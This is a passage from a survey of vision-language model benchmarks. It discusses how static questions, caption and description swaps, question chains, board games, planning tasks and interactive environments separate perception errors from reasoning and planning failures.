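| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% | 34% |

These scores are higher than ordinary accuracy would be, because each model tried every question five times and a question counts as solved if at least one try was correct. If all the questions were equally hard, a score of 23% with five tries would correspond to about 5% with one. With 100 questions, the margin of error at 23% is about eight points, so the ranking of the five models is uncertain. Newer models may well score higher.

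ZeroBench shows that a fixed question can still be very hard for strong models, but not that the number of steps makes it hard. Access to Python roughly doubled the scores, but a model can use it to enlarge a detail in a picture as well as to carry out a long calculation.

VisReason gives better evidence that length matters. Graduate students adapted its 1,505 questions from puzzle websites and Chinese civil service exams (*Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?*, 2026). The questions cover ten kinds of task, such as Sudoku, board games, spotting differences between two pictures and working out where a photograph was taken. The students removed questions that needed outside knowledge or that a model could answer from the text alone. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 47.5%, while ten graduate students, who answered questions in areas they were good at, averaged 71.4%. Gemini 3 Pro ran at low reasoning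 effort in this test, and newer models have since overtaken it.

VisReason tested whether three models knew the rules by giving them ten easy Sudoku puzzles and ten easy board-game problems in the same format as the main test. All three models solved every problem, but they did poorly on the benchmark's own Sudoku puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 6.0%, Qwen3-VL-30B scored 8.5%, and GPT-5-mini scored between 8.0% and 15.0%, depending on its reasoning effort. People scored 45.6%. The models could evidently read a grid and apply the rules, so their failures on the harder puzzles probably came from the longer chains of deduction. However, ten easy puzzles are a small sample, and some of the harder ones are unusual Sudoku variants that may also be harder to read.

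Other benchmarks record how many steps each question needs. For *BEAR-Bench*, Chubarova, Kuleshova and colleagues (2026) had 13 people with technical degrees write 1,000 questions about dense pages from financial reports and scientific papers, in English and Russian. The writers also estimated the number of steps for each question, which ranged from two to more than ten, with four or five the most common. The best of 16 models, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 75.4%.

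If every step had a 5% risk of a mistake, accuracy, not counting lucky guesses, would fall from about 90% on two-step questions to 60% on ten-step ones. Chubarova and colleagues found no steady fall for the three leading models they examined. Accuracy also held up on longer questions for the open Qwen3.5 models, which are trained on long chains of reasoning. It dropped only for the older Qwen3-VL models without such training, on questions with seven or more steps.

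Chubarova and colleagues conclude that leading models are limited more by what they can see on the page than by how well they follow a long argument. This is plausible, but the step counts are rough. They treat the counts as descriptive labels, not as a measure of difficulty, because different people divide up the same task differently. A long sum of clearly printed numbers may be easier than a single reading from a crowded chart.

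Some systems get much worse as questions require more steps. *VISPATH* (2026) tests systems on questions that require identifying something in a picture and then following a series of links between stored facts. Two methods that plan their route mainly from the question's text, and cannot revise it based on the picture, did 54.2% and 59.7% worse with four links than with two.

### Giving a model the facts in words

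To find out whether a model failed to see something or failed to reason about it, researchers can supply the visual facts as text. If the model then succeeds, it probably failed to see them in the image. *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models* found that text descriptions of computer-generated scenes raised older models' accuracy by 18% on one dataset compared with images.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, developed this method with 1,391 puzzles similar to those in IQ tests, some using geometric shapes and others realistic pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the realistic puzzles, scoring 78.2% compared with 97.7% for people, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the geometric ones, scoring 70.9% to people's 90.3%.

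GPT-5.2 drafted descriptions of the panels and answer options for 209 of the realistic puzzles, and people corrected them. The descriptions list what is visible without revealing the rule or the answer. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used them in two experiments.

In one, a model had to describe the puzzle, reason about it and answer, all in one reply. GPT-5.2 then judged whether the model's description matched the corrected one. The published percentages imply these counts:

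| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with a faulty description | Accuracy with a correct description | Accuracy with a faulty description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 153 | 141 (92%) | 52% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 101 | 61 (60%) | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 14 (44%) | 91% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 3 (16%) | 91% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 4 (16%) | 88% | 88% |

The share of wrong answers that came with a faulty description fell from 92% for the weakest model to 16% for the two newest. This may not mean that perception is now a minor problem and that reasoning causes most of the remaining errors.

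The last column suggests that a description doesn't always reflect what the model understood. GPT-4o almost always answered wrongly after a faulty description, so its descriptions do seem to reflect what it had understood. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were right just as often after a faulty description as after a correct one. They may have left out details they had seen, or worked out the answer before writing the description. The judge may also have been too strict. It disagreed with people on about 6% of Claude Opus 5's descriptions, roughly 13, and it marked only 30 as faulty.

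Wrong answers that follow a correct description are easier to interpret. Claude Opus 5 gave 16 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 21. If the judge was right about the descriptions, the models had written down the facts they needed and still chose the wrong option.

In the other experiment, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave three older models the corrected description along with the picture. On puzzles that ask for the next item in a sequence, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 66.7%, and LLaVA's rose by 41.7 points. GPT-4o gained between 2.0 and 5.9 points on the three kinds of puzzle and still missed 10–17% of them. Perception errors therefore explain much of the weaker models' difficulty but little of GPT-4o's. Part of the gain may come from the text format, though, because language models often perform better with words than with images.

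These results apply only to the 209 puzzles in the benchmark that people could describe fully in words. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues left out all puzzles about rotated figures and three-dimensional shapes, where seeing is probably hardest. When they let o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, use code to crop, zoom and rotate the pictures, its accuracy on rotation puzzles with realistic images rose from 40.2% to 91.8%. The tool also gave o3 extra computation, so we can't credit the whole gain to better seeing.

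On dense documents, by contrast, Chubarova and colleagues examined 62 wrong answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that most involved misread text or symbols, or evidence taken from the wrong place on the page. They chose the 62 to cover a variety of documents and difficulty levels, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the model's errors overall. Small details clearly matter on these pages. Halving the width and height of the images cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 49.6% to 33.0%, and quartering them cut it to 4.7%.

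The share of perceptual errors therefore depends on the model and the material. Perception accounts for most errors by a leading model on crowded pages, but perhaps one in six by leading models on puzzles that are easy to put into words.

### Swapping the picture for a caption

A cheaper version of this method uses captions written by another model. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on nine benchmarks, giving them the questions once with the picture and once with a caption by InternVL3-14B instead. It also tested them with no image, a white image and random noise. In roughly a third of the 72 combinations of model and benchmark, the models did at least as well with the caption as with the picture.

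Models can score as well with a caption as with the picture for two different reasons. On CountBench, the models averaged 78.6% with the pictures and 9.5% without any image, so they needed the visual information, but a caption can supply it by stating how many objects there are. On MMMU, they averaged 46.5% with the pictures and 42.7% without. The picture adds so little there that a caption can match it.

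Captions can also be wrong. In one CLEVR scene, a small yellow cube was partly hidden, and the caption described it as apparently "cylindrical or rounded". Asked for the shape of the yellow object, the model answered "a cube" from the picture and "a cylinder" from the caption. CLEVR was one of the benchmarks where the model did clearly better with pictures than with captions, and such errors may explain part of the gap. When a model does worse with a caption, we can't tell whether the facts are hard to put into words or the caption is wrong.

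VisReason reports a similar experiment to show that its benchmark depends on visual evidence. Replacing the images with captions reduced Qwen3-VL-32B's score on VisReason by 48.12%, compared with less than 6.35% on MMMU, MMMU-Pro and MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. The 48.12% must be a share of the original score, because the reasoning version of this model scored only 22.1% on VisReason with the images, so the drop was probably only about 11 percentage points.

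They argue that models that do well from captions are reasoning in language rather than from visual evidence. This matters for testing visual reasoning, but it has little bearing on whether a question tests multi-step reasoning. A model that works through a long accounting problem from an accurate transcript of a table still reasons through several steps. A caption experiment measures how much of the needed information captions preserve, which doesn't determine how many steps of reasoning the question requires.

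A benchmark can also vary the help it gives in smaller steps. *Sci-MMR* (2026) uses 235 questions about figures and tables in scientific papers. Eight models answer them from the captions alone, from the original images alone, from the images plus a written statement of the relevant evidence, and from the images plus a tool for cropping and magnifying. A model that fails with the images alone but succeeds when the evidence is written out probably failed to find or read that evidence in the images.

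### Breaking a problem into a chain of questions

A description helps separate seeing from reasoning, but it doesn't show at which step the reasoning failed. *V-REX* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by turning 702 problems into chains of two to six questions, averaging 3.57. PhD-level annotators wrote the chains and checked one another's work in two rounds.

One problem shows a road accident and asks who is mainly responsible. Asking about the condition of the two vehicles would help answer this, but asking how many vehicles there are would not. Fan and colleagues use each chain of questions to test two skills, planning and following. To test planning, they have the model choose the most useful next question from a list, then give it the correct answer to that question. To test following, they give the model the annotators' questions in order, and it answers each one itself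 by picking from a list of options.

They also counted how often a model still answered the final question correctly after at least one mistake along the way. These are results for four models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Planning | Following | Final answer right after a planning mistake | Final answer right after a following mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 84.6% | 84.3% | 53.6% |
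| o3 | 86.1% | 84.2% | 80.6% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 76.4% | 78.9% | 56.5% |
| InternVL3-38B | 81.6% | 73.5% | 65.1% | 52.9% |

Small models were generally better at answering the sub-questions (following) than at choosing them (planning). Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, scored 71.1% on following and 57.1% on planning. A single score for the final answers would not have shown this difference.

An unhelpful question usually did little damage, presumably because the model could still look at the picture. Wrong answers to sub-questions did more harm, but models still recovered from them more than half the time. The earlier calculation assumed that after one mistake, a model could reach the right answer only by a lucky guess. If a model that got each of ten steps right 95% of the time recovered from mistakes as often as GPT-5 did in the following test, it would score about 81% instead of 70%.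 With that recovery rate, a score of 70% would imply only about 90% accuracy per step. Estimating the reliability of each step from a final score therefore requires knowing how often the model recovers.

V-REX accepts only one question at each step as the right one, so a model with a different but workable plan loses points. This may explain why GPT-5 scored 84.6% on following but only 58.1% on planning in problems that involve searching a picture, such as counting and word puzzles. Fan and colleagues suggest that the annotators' routes may not match the way models search. GPT-5 also wrote the incorrect options for the planning test, which could have made them easier for it to recognise. A mistake on a sub-question shows which step failed, but not whether the model misread the picture or drew the wrong inference from it.

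### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to show the steps directly. *MM-THEBench* (2026) gives a judge model the question, the correct answer, a set of reference steps and a list of goals for the reasoning. The judge decides whether the tested model's written steps meet each goal and marks any failure caused by a hallucination, meaning something the tested model made up.

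This method gives much more detail than a final answer, but as with labelled reasoning traces, a valid argument may not resemble the reference. Written reasoning is also not always available. *WorldBench* (2026) reports that some models do not return their private reasoning to testers.

More seriously, the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Models can write convincing reasoning about images they never received. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that a model may do hidden computation before it writes its description. The newest models' high accuracy after faulty descriptions is consistent with that warning.

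Experiments that change whether or how much a model reasons give better evidence than reading its written reasoning. Chubarova and colleagues told four open models to extract the information from the page and work step by step. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct improved from 25.4% to 39.1%, so writing out the steps must have helped it reach some of the answers. The other three, which already reason before answering, changed by less than 1.5 points. On VisReason, the same kind of instruction raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.1 points, and it made no difference or lowered scores on tasks such as spotting differences and counting patterns. Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 28.1% to 33.2%. Extra reasoning seems to help much less when the model has missed the right details in the picture.

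A mistake in a model's written steps can help explain a wrong answer. If a model writes that a bar on a chart is at 40 when it is at 60, and its final answer follows from 40, the misreading very likely caused the error. Correct steps are weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, because it could also write them if it had reached the answer another way.

Many older benchmarks ask questions too short to test multi-step reasoning, but static questions can test it, since a fixed Sudoku puzzle can require a long chain of deductions. A correct answer to a new, long question with no list of options is good evidence that a model did the necessary work in some way, because the answer would be very hard to guess. However, a wrong answer does not show which step failed, and a correct one does not show which route the model took. Researchers can narrow down the cause with descriptions and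 sub-questions. These are static tests too, so the limitation comes from relying on a single final answer, not from fixing the questions in advance.

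## Planning and interaction in fixed questions and in play

Longer questions address the complaint that VQA benchmarks require too little reasoning. They don't address the separate complaint that a model taking a static test, unlike a system acting in the world, doesn't affect what it sees next.

In a static test, a model M receives an image o and a question q and returns one answer:

a = M(o, q)

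In an interactive test, the model chooses an action aₜ at each step t, based on its instructions and everything it has seen and done up to the current image oₜ. That action affects the next image:

aₜ = M(instructions, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

oₜ₊₁ = the view of the environment after aₜ

The makers of a static item choose its image before the model does anything. A static item therefore can't score four abilities:

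- seeking information, such as opening a drawer to see what is inside, because the item already contains every image the model will get
- recovering from the model's own mistakes, because any mistake in the picture is someone else's
- adapting to an opponent, because nobody responds to the model's answer
- carrying a plan through, because the item ends once the model has stated the plan

Suppose two models each choose a good action 95% of the time while a task is on course. Once the task has gone wrong, Model A puts it right at 80% of steps and Model B at only 10%. If p is the chance that the task is on course now, the chance at the next step is

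0.95p + r(1 − p)

where r is 0.8 for Model A and 0.1 for Model B. After 20 steps, the task is on course 94% of the time for Model A and 68% for Model B. A static test made from pictures of tasks that are going well would score both models at 95%. Adding pictures of tasks that have gone wrong would separate them, but the test's makers would have to predict which mistakes each model makes.

The argument is weaker for some tasks than for others. If the model can see everything that matters at the start and each action has a predictable effect, as in stacking blocks, a complete plan written in advance can be as good as one made step by step. Interaction then mainly lets the model notice its errors. If some information is hidden or an opponent is also acting, a fixed list of actions will usually fail.

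### Six board games

*Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* (Wang, Zhuang and Wu, 2025) lists five faults in existing benchmarks. Some VQA questions don't need the image, training data may contain test items, scoring rules suit only short replies, developers prompt their models in different ways, and most benchmarks stop after one exchange. Only the last fault is an argument for interactive tests, because benchmark makers can repair the others without adding interaction, for instance with blind tests, new items and a common prompt.

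Wang and colleagues propose games as the remedy. A game's rules can serve as the same prompt for every model, its results are clear, and a simulator can generate new positions. They also expect little contamination because they believe game data is largely absent from training sets. That absence is doubtful for chess, since books and websites contain a vast number of recorded games.

Their benchmark, LVLM-Playground, uses tic-tac-toe, Reversi, Sudoku, Minesweeper, Gomoku (five in a row) and chess. They chose turn-based games because the models of the time were too slow for games in real time. Each game has four tasks:

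1. The model sees a randomly filled board and transcribes it as a grid of numbers. Its score is the share of cells it gets right.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about a random board, such as which row contains the most black pieces.
3. The model sees a position that follows the rules of the game and names one legal move.
4. The model plays a whole game. In games for two players, its opponent is a search program, which for chess is the strong engine Stockfish.

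They tested eight models from 2024, all long since surpassed, using 2,000 samples for each of the first three tasks and 100 games per model.

In Reversi, for example, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

| Model | Cells transcribed | Questions answered | Legal moves | Playing score |
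|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.2% | 69.4% | 25.5% | 70.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.2% | 52.4% | 15.5% | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 44.0% | 7.0% | 94.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 35.9% | 40.9% | 17.4% | 40.0 |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 26.7% | 12.7% | – |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread about one cell in every two boards, yet it named a legal move only twice as often as random guessing. After the correction for guessing used earlier for MMMU-Pro, its success rate was about 58% on the questions and about 15% on naming a legal move.

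The legal-move task is a fixed question, since the model sees one picture and gives one reply. Claude therefore had trouble even without interaction. It may have failed to apply the trapping rule, or it may have found a legal square and given the wrong coordinates. The prompt asked only for a move in a set format and did not ask the model to reason first, so a different prompt might have raised the score.

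### How little the models played

The playing scores are hard to interpret because they add several things together. In Reversi, a model gets 10 points for each move it makes, 20 for each of its discs on the board at the end, and 1,000 for a win. Wang and colleagues also end the game and count it as a loss after three illegal moves.

A Reversi player starts with two discs, worth 40 points in total. All five of the open models scored 40.0, so none of them made a legal move in any game. Random guessing would have done better, since four of the 64 squares are legal at the start and a player with three random tries would find one in about 18 games out of 100. The models may have kept repeating the same illegal square. The prompt gives A1, D4 and H8 as examples of how to write a move, and none of these is legal at the start.

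Claude's score of 70.0 suggests that it probably made one legal move per game and then three illegal ones. A legal first move leaves the model with four discs, and the opponent's reply takes one of them. One move and three discs are worth 10 + 60 = 70 points. The scores of GPT-4o and Gemini fit about two moves per game. A full game has about 30 moves for each player, so none of these models got far enough to show whether it could plan or adapt to an opponent.

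The scores for other games have similar problems. A win at tic-tac-toe earns 50 points, but the opponent's search program considers every possible continuation and should never lose. The best a model can do is draw, which earns 70 points if the model moves first. The highest score was 31.0.

GPT-4o's transcription scores are probably a poor measure of how well it reads images, because it often replied that it could not read them. In chess, GPT-4o and two open models all transcribed exactly 27.1% of squares correctly, which suggests that they gave the same stock reply, such as an empty board. Yet GPT-4o named a legal chess move 50.9% of the time, compared with 13.3% for Claude, which had transcribed twice as many squares correctly. Common moves such as bringing out a knight are legal in many positions, so a model can sometimes score by naming a move memorized from chess books. Models can therefore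 use prior knowledge as a shortcut in interactive tests too, and a blind test would help to find such shortcuts.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the language of play without understanding the rules, since many described sensible strategies and then made illegal moves. The static legal-move task supports this conclusion for Reversi. The full games add little evidence because they ended almost immediately.

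### Asking for a plan without carrying it out

Some researchers deliberately test planning without action, because when a robot fails to clear a table, a test of the whole task may not show whether the plan or the grip was at fault. In *Plan-Bench*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) test only the plan. They wrote more than 2,500 questions by hand and kept the 699 that three reviewers all accepted. Of these, 230 test multi-step planning. Some ask for a sequence of actions that follows a set of ordering rules, and others ask for a way to turn one arrangement of objects into another, or for a route through a building.

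Most of the questions are open-ended, and a plan often has several correct versions. Feng and colleagues therefore attached notes to such questions listing, for example, which steps can be reordered, and gave the notes to a model judge. The judge agreed with people on all 200 replies checked, so its error rate is probably below about 1.5%.

| Model | Planning questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
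| Qwen3.8-Max | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.5% | 51.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.9% | 46.4% |
| Random baseline | 4.3% | 6.5% |

Qwen3.8-Max's planning score has a margin of error of about five points. The average also doesn't show the large differences between kinds of plan. Kimi K3 solved only 10% of the 50 rearrangement problems, although it did well on most other tasks.

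These questions seem to require several steps. Ten models have a setting that lets them reason at length before answering, and turning it on raised their planning scores by 31.1 points on average, compared with 15.2 points on questions about spatial layout. If models could usually recognise the right plan immediately, extra reasoning would help much less.

Plan-Bench can test how well a model uses information, but not how well it looks for it. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues asked models about spatial relations in a scene, giving them one informative view and then adding two or four misleading ones. With four misleading views, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 68.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 93.2% to 22.7% for Qwen3.5-2B. The models only had to choose between views that someone else took, whereas a system that acts must also decide which views to get.

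Feng and colleagues suggest that larger models have more potential as planners for robots. They did not run any of the plans on a robot or in a simulator, so the link between planning scores and successful execution remains a guess.

### Letting a solver find the plan

*Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) divides planning between a vision-language model and a solver, which is an ordinary search program. The model takes pictures as input and writes a description in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal language for planning problems. The description lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that should hold at the end. The solver then finds the sequence of actions.

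For example, a description of coloured blocks might state that the red block is on the table, the blue block is on the red one, and nothing is on the blue one. If the goal is to put the red block on the blue one, the solver works out that a robot must first move the blue block to the table. A simulator runs the plan from the true starting position and checks whether it reaches the true goal, so any plan that works counts as correct. In V-REX's question chains, by contrast, a workable plan could lose points.

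He and colleagues used three sets of problems. The first was an existing set of computer-drawn blocks. For the second, they stacked real blocks for 102 problems, which need 12 steps on average, and photographed each stack from four positions with a camera on a robot arm. The third was 150 problems from ALFRED, a simulated household, with four to six pictures each.

Both GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B did much better on all three sets when they wrote a description for the solver than when they wrote the plan directly. Every description followed the language's grammar, so the failures came from the descriptions' content. The models left out true facts more often than they added false ones. A model might record that a block was on the table but omit that nothing was on top of it, and without that fact the solver could not move the block. Qwen3-VL was clearly worse at recording the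 starting facts, which it had to get from the pictures, than the goal, which it could read in the instructions. GPT-5.2 was about equally good at both.

The title's claim that these models "cannot plan" is too strong. He and colleagues limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room to work through 12 steps, and they suggest that a lack of long reasoning explains the poor direct plans. Plan-Bench's gains from longer reasoning also suggest this. The method also measures the model and solver together. The solver does the planning and the model mainly contributes perception and translation, which is an advantage in a test of perception.

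The model receives only the starting scene as input, so the test is static even though a simulator checks the plan. If a block slipped halfway through, the plan would fail, and the model would receive no input showing the slip.

### What fixed tests save

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Static and Plugged*, argue that robots usually succeed or fail at a few key moments, such as identifying the right object or gripping it in the right place. The path between those moments often matters little, except in navigation. They therefore built a benchmark from single frames and compared its costs with those of other ways of testing:

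| | Static images | Simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $0 | $100–$1,000 | more than $10,000 |
| Data per task | under 1 MB | 1–5 GB | set up on site |
| Preparation | minutes | hours to days | days to weeks |
| Time per task | about 0.1 seconds | about 10 seconds | about 10 seconds |

At these speeds, 1,000 static items take less than two minutes and 1,000 short simulated tasks take nearly three hours. The 0.1-second figure excludes the long reasoning of recent models, which would narrow the gap. Static items are also easier to repeat exactly, because every model sees the same images in the same order. In an interactive test, two models that choose different opening moves then face different problems.

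Xiao and colleagues tried to test some of what interaction tests by including frames from between half and three-quarters of the way through a task. The model has to work out how much of the task is done and what to do next. The best of 19 VLMs, most of them from 2024 or early 2025, scored 88.7% on planning a task from its first frame but only 53.1% on these middle frames. The result suggests that testing only plans made in advance overestimates a model's planning ability. However, the frames come from tasks performed by other systems or people, so the test doesn't measure how a model handles its own mistakes.

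### Questions and episodes on the same subject

Fixed questions and interactive tests are easier to compare when they cover the same subject. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses both to test topology, the study of relations that stay the same under bending and stretching, such as whether a loop of rope is knotted. Its main set has 2,400 fixed questions of eight kinds and 1,500 planning episodes of five kinds, half of them easy and half hard.

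The planning episodes are interactive, with a simulator updating the scene after every action. An episode succeeds if the scene reaches the goal within a limited number of steps. These are the five tasks:

- Pipe: rotate pieces of pipe until all of them connect to the source.
- One Stroke: draw one line from corner to corner that separates cells of different colours.
- Swap: reach a target arrangement of lettered blocks by swapping one block at a time with the empty cell.
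- Chat Noir: block cells one at a time to trap a cat that keeps moving.
- Untangle: move the ends of ropes until none of them cross.

Only Chat Noir has anything like an opponent. In the other four tasks, the board changes only when the model acts, so a model that read the board correctly could in principle plan every move at the start. These tasks test whether a model can carry out a plan and correct errors, but they hardly test whether it can seek information or adapt to an opponent.

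All 13 models scored lower on the planning episodes than on the questions. These are the five strongest:

| Model | Questions | Planning episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3% | 19.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.6% | 8.0% |
| Random choice | 7.9% | 0.5% |

Ge and colleagues take the gap as a sign that planning reveals failures that questions miss. But part of the gap comes from the tests themselves, since random answers score 7.9% on the questions and random actions score almost nothing in the episodes. The questions and episodes also use different scenes, and nothing ensures that they are equally hard. On the easy level, GPT-6 Astra scored higher on the episodes (81.9%) than on the questions (76.3%), as did people (99.9% and 94.2%).

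GPT-6 Astra's gap comes entirely from the hard level, where its score fell to about 43% on the questions and 17.7% on the episodes. A long episode gives a model many chances to make an error that it can't undo, so one would expect small errors to add up to a drop like this.

Ge and colleagues assigned one main cause to each of 910 failures by Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model InternVL3.5. On the questions, 47.5% of failures came from misreading the scene and 33.8% from not following instructions, which included replies that ran out of space before giving an answer. Wrongly predicting the effect of an action, making an illegal move and choosing a poor move together caused 50.9% of failures in the episodes but only 11.4% on the questions. The episodes therefore seem to test abilities that the questions test very little.

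Some episode failures had simpler causes. In Swap, any block can trade places with the empty cell, but on easy boards both models played as if only neighbouring blocks could move, as in a sliding puzzle. Misunderstanding the task accounted for 67.1% of Swap failures. In Pipe, 90% of failures came from misreading the picture.

Ge and colleagues separated planning from interaction more cleanly. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on visual questions and planning tasks, and in the planning tasks it had to write its whole sequence of actions after seeing only the first picture. Training raised its average score from 14.2% to 51.5% on five kinds of question, but only from 0.2% to 6.3% on four planning tasks. Planning was much harder for this model even without interaction, so the difficulty lay largely in producing a long correct sequence. A larger model might behave differently.

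A simulator can also catch false successes that a static test of the end result would accept. Ge and colleagues had six video generators produce clips of three planning tasks being solved. The final frame showed a solved board in up to 35.2% of a generator's clips for a task, but none of the 1,890 clips reached a solution using only legal steps.

### Do fixed scores predict success in acting?

The lack of interaction in static benchmarks would matter less if their scores reliably predicted success in acting. Xiao and colleagues tested this for Octo, a small model that controls a robot arm. They scored its predicted movements for 50 tasks against recordings of a person guiding the arm, then ran the same tasks on a real robot. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.66.

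This correlation is fairly strong, but it compares tasks, not models. It shows that the static test can identify which tasks Octo will find hard, but not whether the test would rank two models correctly. With 50 tasks, the true correlation could be from about 0.47 to 0.79. Xiao and colleagues did not measure the gap between static and real performance for high-level planning, which is the part that VLMs do. They assume this gap is often negligible.

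In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned nine open VLMs into robot controllers by adding a small output layer, which made up less than 1% of each model, and training them on recorded robot movements. The original models' scores on VQA benchmarks correlated closely with the controllers' success in the Calvin simulator but showed no apparent relation to success in two other simulators, SimplerEnv and Libero.

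| Original model | Calvin (tasks completed in a row, out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

The simulators also rank the models differently. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine models, came last in Calvin and first in SimplerEnv. Across all nine, the rank correlation between Calvin and SimplerEnv is about −0.65, so models that did well in one tended to do badly in the other. With only nine models, the negative correlation could be chance, but no single VQA score could have predicted both rankings.

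Random variation could also hide a real relation. Each SimplerEnv score comes from 96 attempts and has a margin of error of about ten points, while the nine scores span less than 16 points. Zhang and colleagues reported the best result from several settings and stages of training, which adds noise. For PaliGemma and Kosmos-2, they also had to estimate general ability from results on the models' own tasks.

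Their training experiment is better evidence because it changed the model's VQA scores and then measured its control performance. Extra training on spatial questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on VSI-Bench by about 15%, and training on questions about robot recordings raised its score on that dataset's own test by 60%. Neither made it a better controller in Calvin, and most such training made the results slightly worse and less consistent. Part of the VSI-Bench gain may have come from learning the benchmark's answer patterns, as in the experiment where a model improved almost as much without the videos. But VQA scores tracked success most closely in Calvin, so better answers should be most likely to help there.

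Later work has reused this set-up. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.154 between VQA scores and SimplerEnv success for eight of the models. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.6, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate relation in either direction. It also isn't independent of Zhang and colleagues' result. *Robobench* (2025) replaces general VQA scores with scores on several groups of questions about robots and their surroundings, and compares each group's scores with success in Calvin and Libero, again for eight models. With so many comparisons and so few models, some high correlations will probably appear by chance.

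All of these studies involve controlling a robot arm, which is far from what VQA items ask about. MindTopo is closer to a fair test, because the same models answer the questions and take the actions, with no retraining. Its 13 models rank in nearly the same order on the questions and the episodes, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. Most of that agreement comes from the gap between a few strong models and the rest, which were close to random on the episodes. Among models with similar scores, question results predicted episode results poorly. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same on the questions, but GPT-5.5 solved nearly one and a half times as many episodes.

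## Building interactive tests and scoring them

A static test item can be scored against a stored answer, but an interactive test needs an environment that responds to whatever a model does and a rule for recognising success in it. *V-MAGE* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) had models play five simple video games, including Pong and Flappy Bird. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests in solving unfamiliar puzzles, wrote 135 original puzzle games for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, in which a model controls a simulated humanoid robot.

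| | V-MAGE | ARC-AGI-3 | AA-Robotics-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Five video games with more than 30 levels | 135 puzzle games, each with several levels | Ten household and factory tasks |
| What the model sees | Its latest screenshots, usually three | A 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours | The view from the robot's head camera |
| What it can do | Press the game's buttons | Press up to five keys, undo, or click a cell | Move a robot with 29 joints and two hands |
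| Does it know the goal? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Score | Game points compared with other players | Levels finished and actions used | Final state of the scene, with partial credit |

### The world and the controls

An environment has to run fast and give the same result whenever a player repeats the same moves. The ARC-AGI-3 team began with Unity, a commercial game engine, but found it too slow and wrote its own engine with a target of 1,000 frames per second. The team needed the speed because programs play each game for up to a million moves at a time before any model plays it.

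For V-MAGE, Zheng and colleagues looked for games that a model could not easily turn into text. In a board game like those in LVLM-Playground, a model can write out the position and then reason from the text. It is much harder to write down the path of a bird falling towards a gap between two pipes. V-MAGE supplies several screenshots because one frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving. According to Zheng and colleagues, Orak, another video-game benchmark, gives models the state of play mainly as text, so it tests vision much less.

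ARC-AGI-3 shows people a coloured grid, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that models receive each frame as text. Models' scores are therefore evidence about exploring and planning, but not about reading images.

The choice of controls can matter as much as the choice of world. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Tests at the data company Toloka found the opposite pattern. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time at picking the right object when it chose movements from the camera images, but only 25% of the time on an easier test when it had to choose ready-made movements by their descriptions. Neither kind of control is always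 better, so a robot score measures the model and its controls together.

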